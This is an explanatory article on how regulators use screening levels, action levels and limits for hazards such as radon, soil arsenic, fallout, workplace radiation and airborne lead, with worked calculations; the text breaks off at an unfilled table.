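# Screening Levels and Action Levels: How Numerical Limits for Hazards Prompt Evaluation or Require Intervention

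## Two jobs that a numerical limit can do

Regulators and public-health agencies manage many hazards by comparing a measurement, such as the lead in a child's blood or the solvent in a soil sample, with a number taken from a law, a technical standard or official advice. These numbers serve two purposes. A screening level is the point at which someone should investigate further, while an action level is the point at which someone should intervene to reduce the exposure. Confusing the two leads people either to see danger when they only have reason to measure again, or to keep measuring when they should reduce the exposure.

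The same number can serve as both a screening level and an action level, as it does in advice on radon in homes. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into buildings and causes lung cancer. American laboratories report it in picocuries per litre of air (pCi/L), a measure of how often the radon atoms in the air decay. The State of Oregon's *Radon Test Results Risks Summary* advises testing again if the first result is 4 pCi/L or higher, and fixing the house if the average of several tests is above 4. The limit is a screening level when applied to the first result and an action level when applied to the average. The South Carolina Department of Environmental Services publishes much the same sequence as a flow chart, in which a homeowner with a first result between 4 and 8 may choose a long-term test, of 90 days to a year, before deciding what to do. Retesting makes sense because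 radon levels vary with the weather and the season, so one short test is weak evidence, and because a second test costs far less than a ventilation system under the floor.

### Hazard, exposure, dose and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm, and exposure is how much of it reaches someone. A drum of solvent in a locked store is a hazard with almost no exposure. For a chemical, dose is the amount that enters the body, usually expressed per kilogram of body weight per day. For radiation, dose is the energy that the body's tissues absorb, adjusted for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. Risk is the chance and severity of the resulting harm.

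Instruments mostly measure a concentration in soil, air or water, and someone has to calculate the dose from it. *Soil Screening Guidance* (1996), a US Environmental Protection Agency fact sheet on contaminated land, uses as its standard case for effects other than cancer a 15-kilogram child who swallows 200 milligrams of soil a day. If each kilogram of that soil holds 100 milligrams of some metal, the child takes in 0.02 milligrams of the metal a day, or about 0.0013 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A child would take in almost none of the metal if the same soil were under a car park. A concentration limit therefore depends on assumptions about who is on the land and what they do there.

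The dose-response relation describes how the chance or severity of harm changes as the dose increases. Some effects have a threshold, a dose below which the harm does not occur because the body repairs the damage or clears the substance fast enough. Radiation burns of the skin and many kinds of chemical poisoning have thresholds. Toxicologists typically find the highest dose at which they observe no adverse effect and divide it by safety factors. The result is the reference dose, a daily amount that they expect to do no appreciable harm over a lifetime. The hazard quotient is a person's dose divided by the reference dose. If the reference dose for the metal in the example were 0.001 milligrams per kilogram per day, the child's hazard quotient would be about 1.3. That would put the child's dose slightly into the safety margin, but it would not mean that harm is 1.3 times as likely, or likely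 at all.

For other effects, cancer above all, regulators usually assume that no such threshold exists. They take the extra probability of harm to rise in a straight line from zero dose:

extra risk = slope × dose

Under a straight-line model of cancer risk, if a dose of 10 units adds a risk of one in 1,000, then 1 unit adds one in 10,000, and a hundredth of a unit adds one in a million. The line is an assumption at very low doses, because roughly four in ten Americans develop cancer at some time in their lives and no study could detect one additional case per million people. Some scientists think the line overstates the harm of very small doses, and a few think it understates it. Agencies keep it because it is simple and because they would rather overestimate a risk than underestimate it.

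The kind of limit an agency can set depends on how harm varies with dose. If there is a threshold below which a hazard causes no harm, the agency can set a limit under it and expect no harm to anyone who stays below that limit. If harm may begin at zero dose, any limit above zero leaves some risk, and the agency must decide how much to accept. EPA uses both approaches for its soil screening levels, which it calculates from a hazard quotient of 1 for noncancer effects and an extra cancer risk of one in a million for carcinogens. For radon, which is also a carcinogen, EPA recommends fixing a home at 4 pCi/L or more. Because it knows of no safe level, it also suggests that people consider fixing their homes at levels between 2 and 4 pCi/L.

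### Three zones on one scale

A figure in EPA's user's guide, *Soil Screening Guidance* (Clark, Dinan and Henning, 1996), shows how a screening level relates to an action level. The guide was written for Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up the most seriously contaminated land in the United States. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses a slightly altered version of the figure in *Considerations for Defining the Extent of Contamination*, its advice on chemical incidents. The figure is a horizontal line that runs from "zero" contamination to very high contamination, with two boundaries dividing it into three zones.

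Hazard levels below the lower boundary, the screening level, do not warrant further study, while those above the upper boundary, which FEMA calls the action level, clearly warrant a response. Neither conclusion is automatic between the two boundaries, and assessors have to set a goal for the particular site.

EPA meant the lower boundary to save effort. Clark and colleagues describe screening as identifying the areas, contaminants and conditions at a site that need no more federal attention, so that investigators can spend their time and money on the rest. A concentration at or above the screening level justifies further study, "but not necessarily cleanup". It does not make the soil unacceptable, and a screening level alone never makes a response necessary.

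Two sites with the same concentration, between the lower and upper boundaries, can call for different responses. For example, a family might grow vegetables on one plot above a shallow aquifer that feeds its well, while the same soil at another site lies under the asphalt of a fenced depot. Because exposure differs between the sites, an assessor could reasonably order the soil removed from the garden and leave the depot alone. Clark and colleagues therefore allow the right cleanup goal to fall anywhere between the boundaries. Above the upper boundary, a response is required regardless of local conditions, although they still affect how to respond.

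The figure is conceptual and gives no values for either boundary. An agency using the scheme must still calculate or choose both numbers, and it can use different reasoning for each. A screening level can rest on cautious assumptions about a typical site, since a false positive (a harmless case that the test flags) leads only to some extra study. If an action level were equally cautious, the agency would send contractors to places that do not need them.

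### Defining the numbers by function

The terms are used less consistently than the figure suggests. The upper boundary is the "response level" in the 1996 original, and FEMA later changed the term to "action level". Clark and colleagues note that another EPA programme, which oversees cleanup at hazardous-waste facilities, used "action levels" for numbers that served generally the same purpose as soil screening levels. "Action level" therefore refers to the bottom of the middle zone in that programme and the top of it in FEMA's figure. In a note for people living near a contaminated site, last updated in September 2025, EPA says that screening levels "are not the same as cleanup or action levels".

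It is safer to define each term by what happens when a measurement goes over the number:

- A **screening level** is a value whose exceedance calls for further evaluation. Exceeding it does not by itself establish that there is harm or that anyone has a duty to intervene.
- An **action level** is a value whose exceedance calls for intervention to reduce exposure or risk.
- A **limit** is a value that must not be exceeded, so that exceeding it is a breach.

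A company that exceeds a limit has already done something wrong, whereas someone whose measurement exceeds an action level may have broken no rule, and any fault lies in failing to respond. *Lead*, a workplace standard from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), sets a limit of 50 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of workplace air, averaged over an eight-hour shift, which employers must not exceed.

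A limit also doesn't have to be set at the level where harm begins. For drinking water, EPA first sets an unenforceable health goal, then sets an enforceable limit as close to that goal as measurement, treatment technology and, in some cases, cost allow. A water company can therefore comply with a limit that is looser than the health evidence alone would support.

### Four questions for any number

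Since the label on a number is a poor guide to its function, it helps to put four questions to it.

1. What does exceeding it trigger?
2. Is that response binding?
3. On whom does it fall?
4. What may one conclude from a result below it?

Under the definitions above, a number is classified by whether exceeding it triggers evaluation or intervention. Whether it is legally binding is a separate matter. A regulator can impose a strict duty to investigate, and a health agency can recommend expensive repairs without requiring them. OSHA's lead standard has a second, lower number, the "action level" of 30 micrograms per cubic metre. An employer whose workers' exposure reaches it must measure that exposure again at least every six months, so despite its name it is a legally binding screening level. EPA's radon number functions as an action level, although homeowners are not required to follow it.

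Deciding who must respond partly means deciding who pays. OSHA's lead standard requires employers to provide medical surveillance at no cost to workers, whereas a family with radon in the basement generally has to find the money itself. The answer can also vary by place. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a blood lead reference value of 3.5 micrograms per decilitre to identify the young children with the most lead in their blood. Whether a result at or above that value leads to medical or environmental follow-up depends on local laws, regulations and resources, as Ruckart, Jones and colleagues explain in *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value*. The same result could therefore lead to a home inspection in one state but only a leaflet in another.

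Results below a limit are the easiest to misread, because "below the level" sounds like "safe". A low result supports only the conclusion that the limit was designed for, under the conditions assumed in setting it. EPA's soil screening levels assume a residential setting and certain routes of exposure, such as swallowing soil or breathing dust. If residents also eat fish from a contaminated pond or raise livestock on the land, EPA wants investigators to evaluate those routes separately, whatever the soil result. A result below the blood lead value supports even less. That value is a percentile, set so that 97.5% of American children aged one to five fall below it, and the CDC warns that lead may still harm a child who is under it.

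The table applies the questions to five limits whose labels often mislead. Two of these limits do not appear above. The action level for lead in water is an EPA trigger that public water systems compare with samples from a set of household taps. The reference level comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice many national radiation rules follow.

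| Label | What exceeding it triggers | Binding, and on whom? | What a result below it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA action level (lead in air) | Evaluation: repeat monitoring, medical surveillance | Yes, on the employer | Routine monitoring can stop until conditions change |
| EPA radon action level | Intervention: fix the home | No; advice to households | Some risk remains |
| Lead-in-water action level | Intervention: system-wide steps such as corrosion control | Yes, on the water system | Little about any one tap |
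| ICRP reference level | Intervention: priority for reducing the highest doses | Only where national law adopts it | Keep reducing doses where reasonable |
| CDC blood lead reference value | Evaluation: repeat test, search for the source | No; guidance to doctors and health departments | The child may still suffer harm |

Three of the five limits are called "action levels", but each has a different effect. OSHA's triggers a binding duty to keep checking, the one for water triggers a binding duty to intervene, and the one for radon is advisory.

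The blood lead value is the hardest to classify. At a result of 3.5, the CDC recommends a repeat test, questions about where the lead came from, and counselling on the child's calcium and iron intake. The counselling is a mild intervention, but the value is mainly a screening level, because it prompts an inquiry into the child's surroundings and the CDC lets the states decide at what level anyone must do more.

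## How a chemical screening level is calculated and what exceeding it means

EPA wrote its 1996 soil guidance because Superfund had more contaminated land than anyone could study in detail. More than a thousand sites were on the National Priorities List, the programme's register of the worst ones, and a single site could hold dozens of chemicals. The guidance gave site managers a set of ready-made screening levels, the chemical properties of 110 common contaminants, and equations to fill in with a site's own measurements. The equations covered residents who swallow the soil, breathe its dust and vapours, or drink groundwater contaminated by it. For lack of data, EPA dealt only partly with absorption through the skin and with vapour that seeps into buildings. A 2002 supplement added methods for both, and for workplaces and construction sites.

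Three of EPA's ten regional offices also kept their own screening tables, which differed, according to slides from NEWMOA (2020), an association of waste officials in the north-eastern states. The same soil could therefore pass in one region and fail in another. A single table replaced all three in May 2008, according to EPA's *Technical Services* page. EPA's *Regional Screening Levels (RSLs)*, which the agency developed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, now give levels for soil, air and tap water at homes and workplaces across the country.

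### Running a risk calculation backwards

A risk assessor normally starts with the concentration of a chemical at a site, estimates the dose people receive, and calculates the resulting risk. To calculate a screening level, EPA does the same arithmetic in reverse. It picks a risk small enough to disregard, makes assumptions about how people come into contact with the soil, and solves for the concentration that would produce that risk.

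The targets are a cancer risk of one in a million and a hazard quotient of 1 for other effects, although EPA uses 0.1 at sites with several chemicals. EPA assumes a "reasonable maximum" exposure, that of someone who has more contact with the soil than most people do, but still a plausible amount. The remaining input is a toxicity value. For effects other than cancer, this is the reference dose, which EPA considers uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten. For cancer, it is the slope factor, the extra lifetime probability of cancer for each milligram of the chemical per kilogram of body weight per day. EPA uses a plausible upper-bound estimate of the slope, so the true risk is probably lower than the calculated one.

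Arsenic in garden soil is an example of how the inputs combine. This calculation covers only swallowed soil and uses the standard assumptions of 1996. The assumptions are that a person lives on the site for 30 years and is there 350 days a year. For the first six years the person is a 15-kilogram child who swallows 200 milligrams of soil a day, and for the other 24 a 70-kilogram adult who swallows 100 milligrams a day. Multiplying each daily amount by the number of years and dividing by body weight gives 80 for childhood and 34 for adulthood, or 114 in total. Childhood contributes more, despite being shorter, because small children swallow more soil and weigh much less.

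Until January 2025, EPA's slope factor for swallowed arsenic was 1.5. The concentration that corresponds to a cancer risk of one in a million was therefore:

(10⁻⁶ × 70 × 365) / (1.5 × 350 × 114 × 10⁻⁶) = about 0.43 mg/kg

The 70 × 365 averages the dose over the days of a 70-year life. The 10⁻⁶ in the numerator is the target risk, and the 10⁻⁶ in the denominator converts milligrams of soil to kilograms.

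For effects other than cancer, the calculation considers the child alone, since the child gets the largest dose for its weight. The old reference dose for arsenic was 0.0003 milligrams per kilogram per day, so a hazard quotient of 1 corresponds to:

(0.0003 × 15 × 365) / (350 × 200 × 10⁻⁶) = about 23 mg/kg

EPA publishes whichever number is lower, so cancer determines the level for arsenic.

The equations do not cap the screening level at what is physically possible. For some chemicals of low toxicity, the result exceeds one million milligrams per kilogram, the concentration of the pure chemical. EPA leaves these impossible values in its tables so that users can rescale them to a different target risk.

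### When the level is lower than ordinary soil

The residential soil level for arsenic in EPA's own table was 0.68 mg/kg, as the consultancy Integral reports in *Inorganic Arsenic Human Health Toxicity Update*. It is higher than 0.43 mainly because EPA now assumes the gut absorbs only 60% as much arsenic from soil as from the more soluble forms used in toxicity studies. Dividing 0.43 by 0.6 gives about 0.71. Newer exposure assumptions and the addition of skin contact and dust account for the remaining difference.

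American soils commonly contain several milligrams of naturally occurring arsenic per kilogram. A garden with 5 mg/kg, an ordinary amount, would exceed the screening level sevenfold and have a calculated cancer risk of about seven in a million. A screening level this low can still flag a site, but it can't serve as a cleanup target, because the soil brought in as a replacement would also exceed it.

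The problem became worse when EPA finished a new review of the evidence, *IRIS Toxicological Review of Inorganic Arsenic* (2025). The review raised the slope factor from 1.5, which was based on skin cancer, to 32, which is based on bladder and lung cancer. The Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR, 2026), a federal body that studies health risks to people near contaminated sites, told its health assessors about the change. EPA also cut the reference dose to a fifth of its old value, citing diabetes and heart disease. The table shows how the screening levels change when only the toxicity values are updated.

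| Arsenic in residential soil | With the old toxicity values | With the 2025 values |
|---|---|---|
| Slope factor, per mg/kg per day | 1.5 | 32 |
| Reference dose, mg/kg per day | 0.0003 | 0.00006 |
| Worked example, cancer risk of one in a million | 0.43 mg/kg | 0.02 mg/kg |
| Worked example, hazard quotient of 1 | 23 mg/kg | 4.7 mg/kg |
| EPA's table, with Integral's projection | 0.68 mg/kg | 0.032 mg/kg |

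With the 2025 values, the garden with 5 mg/kg of arsenic has a calculated cancer risk of about 1.6 in 10,000, and a child playing there takes in slightly more than the new reference dose. According to ATSDR, the same method gives a cancer risk of about one in 1,000 from the arsenic in an ordinary diet. If the slope factor is right, natural arsenic is a larger hazard than regulators had thought, but digging up gardens would remove only a small part of that hazard.

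Integral expected EPA to add the new values to its tables in May 2025, but as of March 2026 the newest entry in the tables' change log was from November 2024. The values may not last, and one disputed input can change a chemical's screening level twentyfold. They come from the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), an EPA programme that assessed the toxicity of more than 500 chemicals and is EPA's first choice among its ten sources of toxicity values for screening levels. According to a ProPublica investigation in Salon's *A huge setback* (2026), deputy administrator David Fotouhi ended the programme in a 2026 internal memo and told EPA offices to review their use of its assessments. Fotouhi shares the industry's view that IRIS scientists were far too cautious. EPA's press office replied that the memo would not put people at risk and that any change to a permit or standard would still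 go through public consultation.

### What a result above or below the level supports

Because the inputs are cautious, a result below the screening level is stronger evidence than a result above it. If the calculation overstates a site's risk and still comes out under the target, the true risk is also under the target, which is a good reason to drop the chemical. If it comes out over the target, the true risk could be on either side, so the result is only a reason to find out more about the site.

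A result below the screening level doesn't justify dropping a chemical if the calculation understates exposure. EPA therefore relies on such a result only where the site matches the exposure assumptions. ATSDR's *Health Assessor Newsletter* (2026) advises assessors to consider a lower screening level for lead in soil where the body absorbs more of the lead than the default assumes.

Screening levels for carcinogens use an extra lifetime cancer risk of one in a million (10⁻⁶), the strict end of the range within which EPA makes cleanup decisions. The range extends to one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and EPA warns site managers not to leave a combined cancer risk above that. Within the range, cost, technical feasibility and natural background can all affect the final decision, so a site can exceed the screening level for a carcinogen many times over and still need no work. For example, if a result is above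 the level and better data then confirm a cancer risk of three in a million, that risk alone would not normally lead to a cleanup.

Since EPA assumes that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose, a concentration 100 times the screening level corresponds to the top of the range. EPA knows that some users multiply its cancer levels by 10 or 100 to set "action levels", and it uses asterisks to mark the chemicals for which this would be a mistake. Arsenic is one of them under the old toxicity values. Multiplying its cancer level of 0.43 mg/kg by 100 gives 43 mg/kg, but its level for effects other than cancer is 23 mg/kg. A site manager who didn't act until the concentration reached 43 mg/kg would let a child take in nearly twice the reference dose.

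EPA has a separate set of numbers, the *Regional Removal Management Levels (RMLs)*, for quick interventions such as digging out the worst soil before a full study is complete. EPA calculates them with the same methods as the screening levels, but expects them to correspond to a risk that is "likely to warrant removal action". They are therefore close to action levels, although "likely" leaves room for judgement at the site.

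The Netherlands combined screening and action levels in one national system. In a circular of 2000, the Dutch environment ministry set two values for each of many soil contaminants: a target value, which marked clean soil, and an intervention value, which marked serious contamination. For arsenic in a standard soil, these were 29 and 55 mg/kg. A result above the midpoint, 42 mg/kg, called for further investigation, so the midpoint was in practice the screening level. If the average concentration in at least 25 cubic metres of soil exceeded the intervention value, the site counted as seriously contaminated and in principle had to be cleaned up. The authorities then assessed the risks on the site to decide how urgent the cleanup was.

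The Dutch numbers for arsenic are far higher than the American screening level partly because the ministry derived them differently. It based the target values for metals on concentrations in relatively unpolluted Dutch soil, so that ordinary land would mostly pass. For the intervention values, it considered harm to people and to soil life, and generally took the stricter result. The government has since replaced the target values for soil with "background values". A result below a number based on background concentrations is not evidence that the remaining risk is tiny.

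### Screening a site step by step

ATSDR uses a similar calculation to produce its "comparison values." Its assessors want to know whether people near a site may have been harmed, so they don't plan a cleanup or weigh its cost. ATSDR's *Screening Analysis Steps* sets out the five steps they follow.

1. Review the site's history and the available samples, including where people took them and what they tested for.
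2. List every chemical with its highest concentration in the soil, water or air. For some air measurements an average is more suitable, for example when the assessor has hourly readings and a 24-hour comparison value.
3. Choose a comparison value for each chemical, usually the lowest one available.
4. Keep every chemical whose concentration equals or exceeds its value.
5. Look for reasons to keep chemicals that passed.

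Suppose an assessor has twenty soil samples from a vacant lot next to a school, and nineteen of them contain almost no cadmium. The assessor compares the twentieth, which has the most cadmium, with the comparison value, even though no child would play only on that spot. If that sample doesn't exceed the value, neither do the others. If it does, the assessor estimates a more realistic exposure in the next stage and may well find that cadmium needs no further evaluation.

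A chemical stays on the list at step 4 if it has no comparison value or if its only value covers brief exposure. This rule prevents a common error. A spreadsheet that highlights every number above its limit will leave a chemical with no limit unmarked, so a chemical of unknown toxicity would look safe. ATSDR makes some exceptions for nutrients such as calcium and iron, which rarely do harm at the amounts people encounter in the environment.

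EPA tries to reduce the gaps in its tables by accepting weaker evidence. When its better sources have no toxicity value for a chemical, it may use a "screening" value from the appendix of an assessment that found too little data to support a standard value. EPA marks these values with an X and warns that they are considerably more uncertain. For four PFAS chemicals, a family of very persistent industrial compounds, it uses values from the State of Wisconsin because no other source on its list has any. An uncertain value is more useful than none if exceeding it only leads to more study, but it would be a poor basis for an expensive cleanup.

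The fifth step covers cases where a correct comparison can still give the wrong answer. Assessors also keep any chemical that worries the community, whatever its concentration, because residents will want to see it discussed.

### Where correct screening still misses a hazard

Laboratories can't measure concentrations down to zero. If a laboratory can detect a chemical only above 0.5 mg/kg and the screening level is 0.03 mg/kg, a chemical reported as "not detected" could still be present at sixteen times the screening level. EPA doesn't consider detection limits when it calculates screening levels, and leaves it to each project's sampling plan to specify methods that are sensitive enough. When a chemical isn't detected, ATSDR has its assessors compare the detection limit with the comparison value. They can drop the chemical if the detection limit is lower, but it may need further evaluation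 if the limit is higher.

Combined exposure to a mixture can be too high even when each chemical is below its own screening level. Suppose five solvents all damage the liver, and each is present at a hazard quotient of 0.8. Each is below its level, but together they have a hazard index, the sum of their hazard quotients, of 4. For this reason, EPA recommends its stricter tables, which use a hazard quotient of 0.1, for initial screening of sites where several chemicals might affect the same organ. Ten such chemicals at the stricter levels would have a hazard index of 1. EPA sees less need to adjust the cancer levels, since it would take a hundred carcinogens, each with a risk of one in a million, to reach a combined risk of one in 10,000.

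ATSDR is less cautious about mixtures. It generally expects no health concern when several chemicals are each below a conservative value, though it lets assessors investigate further. This expectation is reasonable when the concentrations are far below those values, but much less so for the five solvents. The two agencies' advice differs mainly in whether to account for mixtures before screening, by lowering the screening level, or afterwards, by using an assessor's judgement.

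A screening level also covers only the routes of exposure in its equation. A metal may be below its screening levels in a family's garden soil, well water and house dust, even though the family is exposed to all three. Some children also eat soil (a behaviour known as pica) and swallow far more than the 200 milligrams in the standard calculation. ATSDR's usual comparison values are low enough to protect these children from most chemicals, but ATSDR found that its value for copper was not, so it tells assessors to use a special one. EPA's screening levels protect only people, so a stream that meets them could still be toxic to fish.

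The largest disagreements between regulators concern vapour intrusion, in which solvents or petrol in the ground give off vapours that enter the building above. *Screening Levels Fact Sheet* (2026), from ITRC, a coalition of state environmental agencies, explains that regulators set the levels by starting from a safe concentration in indoor air and estimating how much the vapour is diluted on its way through the floor. EPA's default is that indoor air contains 3% of the concentration directly under the slab. Delaware therefore multiplies EPA's indoor air levels by 33 to get levels for vapour beneath a floor, according to DNREC's *HSCA Screening Level Table Guidance* (2025).

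That conversion assumes fairly uniform ground and a floor that leaks only through ordinary cracks. A sewer pipe can carry vapour into a bathroom, bypassing the soil and the slab. The sample from under the floor could then be well below its screening level while residents breathe an unsafe concentration. ITRC advises against using the generic levels at such sites, and generally prefers to test the indoor air instead. But paint, cleaning products and traffic put some of the same chemicals into indoor air, and some of the lowest screening levels are below the concentrations found in ordinary homes. Where the background concentration of benzene is higher than the health-based level, for example, some states raise their level to match it, so that they do not attribute benzene from car exhaust to a contaminated site.

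States make these choices very differently. In 2024, Eklund and colleagues compared state levels for six common chemicals, including benzene and the solvent trichloroethylene. As ITRC reports, the highest level for a chemical could be up to 1,000 times the lowest in indoor air, 10,000 times in groundwater and 100,000 times in soil vapour. Some states list fewer than 10 chemicals and others more than 300. Of the 45 states with guidance on the subject, 19 recommend EPA's levels. The differences come from assumptions about toxicity, building use and vapour movement, so they remain even when the procedure is followed correctly. At the widest gap, the same soil vapour reading could be one-hundredth of the level in one state and 1,000 times the level in another.

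## Investigation levels set below a limit in radiation and workplace rules

EPA calculates a soil screening level from toxicity data and an assumed exposure, and investigators apply it to land that may never have had a limit. In workplaces and at nuclear sites, by contrast, an operator controls the source of the hazard and usually already has to meet a limit. Regulators there tend to set the screening level, called an investigation level, at a fraction of that limit, so that someone looks into a rising exposure before it exceeds the limit. An investigation level needs no new estimate of harm, because the limit is already based on one, but whoever sets it has to judge how much exposure varies and how fast it could reach the limit. AI developers have to make the same kind of judgment when they set an alert threshold below a capability threshold.

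### Three ranges of daily intake

*Background Material for the Development of Radiation Protection Standards* (Federal Radiation Council Report No. 2, 1961) describes an early scheme of this kind. The Council, made up of five cabinet secretaries and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, advised US federal agencies on how to protect the public from radioactive material in food, water and air.

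The Council started from a Radiation Protection Guide, an annual dose that agencies should not exceed "without careful consideration of the reasons for doing so". An agency with good reasons could exceed it, so the guide was less strict than a limit. For the thyroid, a gland in the neck that concentrates iodine, the guide was 1.5 rem a year for any one person. (The rem is an older unit of radiation dose, equal to 10 millisieverts, or mSv.) Since nobody measures the thyroid dose of every child in a city, the Council also set an average of 0.5 rem a year for a sample of the exposed group, which allowed for some people receiving three times the average.

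The Council's staff converted this dose into a daily intake of iodine-131 by considering a small child whose thyroid weighs 2 grams, a tenth of an adult's. About 30% of the iodine the child swallows reaches the gland, and half of that is gone after 7.6 days. A steady intake of 80 picocuries a day would then deliver 0.5 rem a year. The Council rounded this up to 100, because the data were not precise enough to justify 80, and made it the top of the middle range. The other two boundaries are 10 and 1,000 picocuries a day.

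| Range | Iodine-131, pCi a day | Strontium-90, pCi a day | What agencies should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–10 | 0–20 | Measure enough to confirm the calculated intake |
| II | 10–100 | 20–200 | Monitor actively and keep routine control of releases |
| III | 100–1,000 | 200–2,000 | Evaluate against the annual guide and, if necessary, bring the intake down |

The Council treated strontium-90, which collects in bone, more strictly. It found that the activities releasing strontium could keep doses well below the guides for bone and bone marrow without undue difficulty, so it set the top of Range II at an intake that would give only a third of those guide doses. For iodine, by contrast, an average intake at the top of Range II would give the full guide dose.

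The Council wanted several steps because the possible responses differ in how disruptive they are and how long they take. Taking extra milk samples disturbs nobody, but condemning food is a major disruption, and building a new water supply for a town takes a long time. The Council also told agencies to watch whether intake was rising or falling. A sharply rising intake in Range I might call for the measures of Range II or III, while an intake in Range III that was already falling because of earlier action might need only those of Range I.

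### When fallout reached the top range

The scheme was soon applied to fallout, the radioactive dust that settles after nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union resumed testing the same month the Council published its ranges, and the United States followed. Cows ate contaminated grass, and children drank the iodine-131 in the cows' milk.

At a 1962 congressional hearing, published as *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*, a witness, Dr Chadwick, discussed estimates showing that average iodine-131 intakes had been in Range III during certain periods. He explained that a daily intake at the top of Range II would add up to the annual guide if it continued all year. A period in Range III therefore did not mean that the year's dose would exceed the guide. Children who took in 300 picocuries a day for two months and 20 a day for the other ten would average about 67 a day over the year, well inside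 Range II.

Officials thus used the bottom of Range III as a screening level. The Federal Radiation Council (1963) forecast more fallout for the next year than in 1962, but still far too little to justify countermeasures. It estimated the whole-body dose from all past tests at 110 millirem over 30 years, about a thirtieth of the dose from natural sources. That figure is a poor guide to the dose from iodine-131, which irradiates one small gland, the thyroid, and the Council dealt with iodine and strontium separately.

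In *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*, one contributor welcomed the ranges because they promised "much needed flexibility". But with that flexibility, an official who saw a high reading in October had to guess the levels in the following months, because the year's average could not be known until the year was over. The Council had also written the ranges for "normal peacetime operations", in which an agency can tell a plant to release less. American agencies could not reduce Soviet fallout at its source, so they could only take measures such as withholding milk. The Council later wrote separate Protective Action Guides for emergencies of that kind.

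### A tenth and three-tenths of the limit

The ICRP later gave much more specific advice for nuclear plants and hospitals, where managers do control the source. *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1977) described three kinds of "reference level", a term that then covered any number used to decide on a course of action but has a narrower meaning today. The ICRP stressed that a reference level was not a limit.

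A recording level is the dose above which a result is worth keeping. ICRP recommended basing it on a tenth of the annual limit and told employers to count everything below it as zero. The annual limit for workers was 50 mSv, so the recording level was 5 mSv a year, or about 0.42 mSv for each monthly reading of a worker's dose badge. Someone who got 0.4 mSv every month would receive 4.8 mSv over the year but have a recorded dose of zero. This error hardly matters for checking compliance with the 50 mSv limit, but it matters more to anyone who later uses the records to study the effects of low doses.

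A result above an investigation level is important enough to justify finding out what happened. For routine monitoring of individuals, ICRP suggested a level of three-tenths of the annual limit, or 15 mSv a year. It wanted employers to scale this to the period each measurement covers, which gives 1.25 mSv for a monthly badge. A worker who gets 5 mSv a month would then exceed the level on the first badge. If the employer instead waited for the running total to pass 15 mSv, the worker would receive that monthly dose for three months before anyone investigated, and would reach the annual limit of 50 mSv after ten months.

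ICRP took the three-tenths figure from its classification of jobs. Where annual doses might exceed three-tenths of the limit, it called for a dose assessment for every worker, a medical examination before the work began, and restricted access to the area. Where doses were very unlikely to go that high, measurements of the workplace were enough. A badge reading above the investigation level may therefore mean that the employer put the job in the wrong class, or that something has changed since.

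Special monitoring after a single event, such as a spill, has a lower investigation level of one-twentieth of the annual limit, or 2.5 mSv. ICRP assumed that one person might be involved in about six such events a year, so six doses at this level would again total three-tenths of the annual limit. For air samplers and other workplace instruments, a common approach was to base the level on how consistent the results normally are. If a sampler has read about 1% of the limit for years and then reads 6%, the air is still well within the limit, but a seal may have failed.

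ICRP advised employers to decide in advance what they would do first when a result exceeded an investigation level. Most monitoring only confirms that conditions are satisfactory, and staff who have filed hundreds of normal results can easily overlook an abnormal one.

ICRP defined its third reference level, the intervention level, so that if a dose does not exceed it, intervention is highly unlikely to be needed. The level was less like an action level than its name suggests, because a dose above it did not settle what to do. Intervention can disrupt normal operation and confuse the chain of responsibility. Exceeding the dose limit did not oblige an employer to take remedial action either. ICRP had set the limits low, for planning work with a source under control, and a countermeasure with serious risks could do more harm than a dose slightly over the limit. If a worker's dose exceeded twice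 the annual limit, ICRP called for a medical review, after which the worker might still return to the same job.

### Why OSHA's action level is usually half the limit

ICRP's fractions were rules of thumb, but government statisticians tried to derive the corresponding number for chemicals in workplace air. OSHA had limits for about 400 substances but few detailed rules on how employers should check that they were meeting them. In 1974 it began to write such rules with the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency. The proposed rules centred on an "action level" of half the permissible exposure limit, which Leidel, Busch and Crouse (1975) explained in *Exposure Measurement Action Level and Occupational Environmental Variability*.

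Under the proposal for 2-butanone, a common solvent, an employer who thought that anyone might be exposed at or above the action level had to measure the worker likely to have the highest exposure. If the result reached the action level, the employer had to identify and measure everyone else who might be exposed at or above it. Workers with exposures between the action level and the limit needed a new measurement at least every two months. Above the limit, the employer had to measure monthly, install controls and notify the worker in writing within five days. Monitoring could stop after two consecutive results below the action level, taken at least a week apart. The action level also triggered training and, for some substances, medical surveillance.

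OSHA has since taken the same approach in standards for individual substances. Its silica standard has an action level of 25 micrograms per cubic metre of air and a limit of 50. The action level in its lead standard is a little above half the limit.

NIOSH and OSHA preferred a trigger level to monitoring every worker regardless of exposure because they thought it would give workers the protection they needed at the least cost to employers. Whether it does depends on how well one low measurement predicts exposure on the days when nobody measures. Leidel and colleagues compared declaring a worker safe after one measurement to accepting a factory's entire production after testing one item.

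### How low one result has to be

The concentration a worker breathes changes from day to day with the amount of work, the weather and the ventilation. It can't fall below zero but is occasionally very high, so the daily averages usually follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. The geometric standard deviation, *g*, measures the spread and would equal 1 if every day were the same. About two-thirds of days lie between the median divided by *g* and the median multiplied by *g*. If the median is 20 and *g* is 2, exposure is between 10 and 40 on about two days in three.

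Leidel and colleagues thought that an employer should be 95% confident that no more than 5% of a worker's days exceed the limit. Leaving out measurement error for the moment, one can find how low a single day's result must be in two steps. In a lognormal distribution, 5% of days are above the median × *g*^1.645. A job is therefore just acceptable if

median = limit × *g*^−1.645

On that job, 5% of days are also below the median × *g*^−1.645. Substituting the median from the first step gives the highest result that should count as a pass:

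limit × *g*^−3.29

If a job is worse than barely acceptable, its median is higher, so a result this low is even less likely. An employer who accepts only results below this value will therefore pass an unacceptable job at most 5% of the time.

The original calculation also allows for errors in sampling and laboratory analysis, with a standard deviation of 10% of the true value. The table compares the two versions. Its last column uses the formula of Leidel and colleagues to give the probability that at least 5% of a worker's days exceed the limit, when the one day measured was exactly half the limit.

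| Day-to-day spread, *g* | Highest passing result, as a fraction of the limit | The same, with 10% measurement error | Risk when the result is half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
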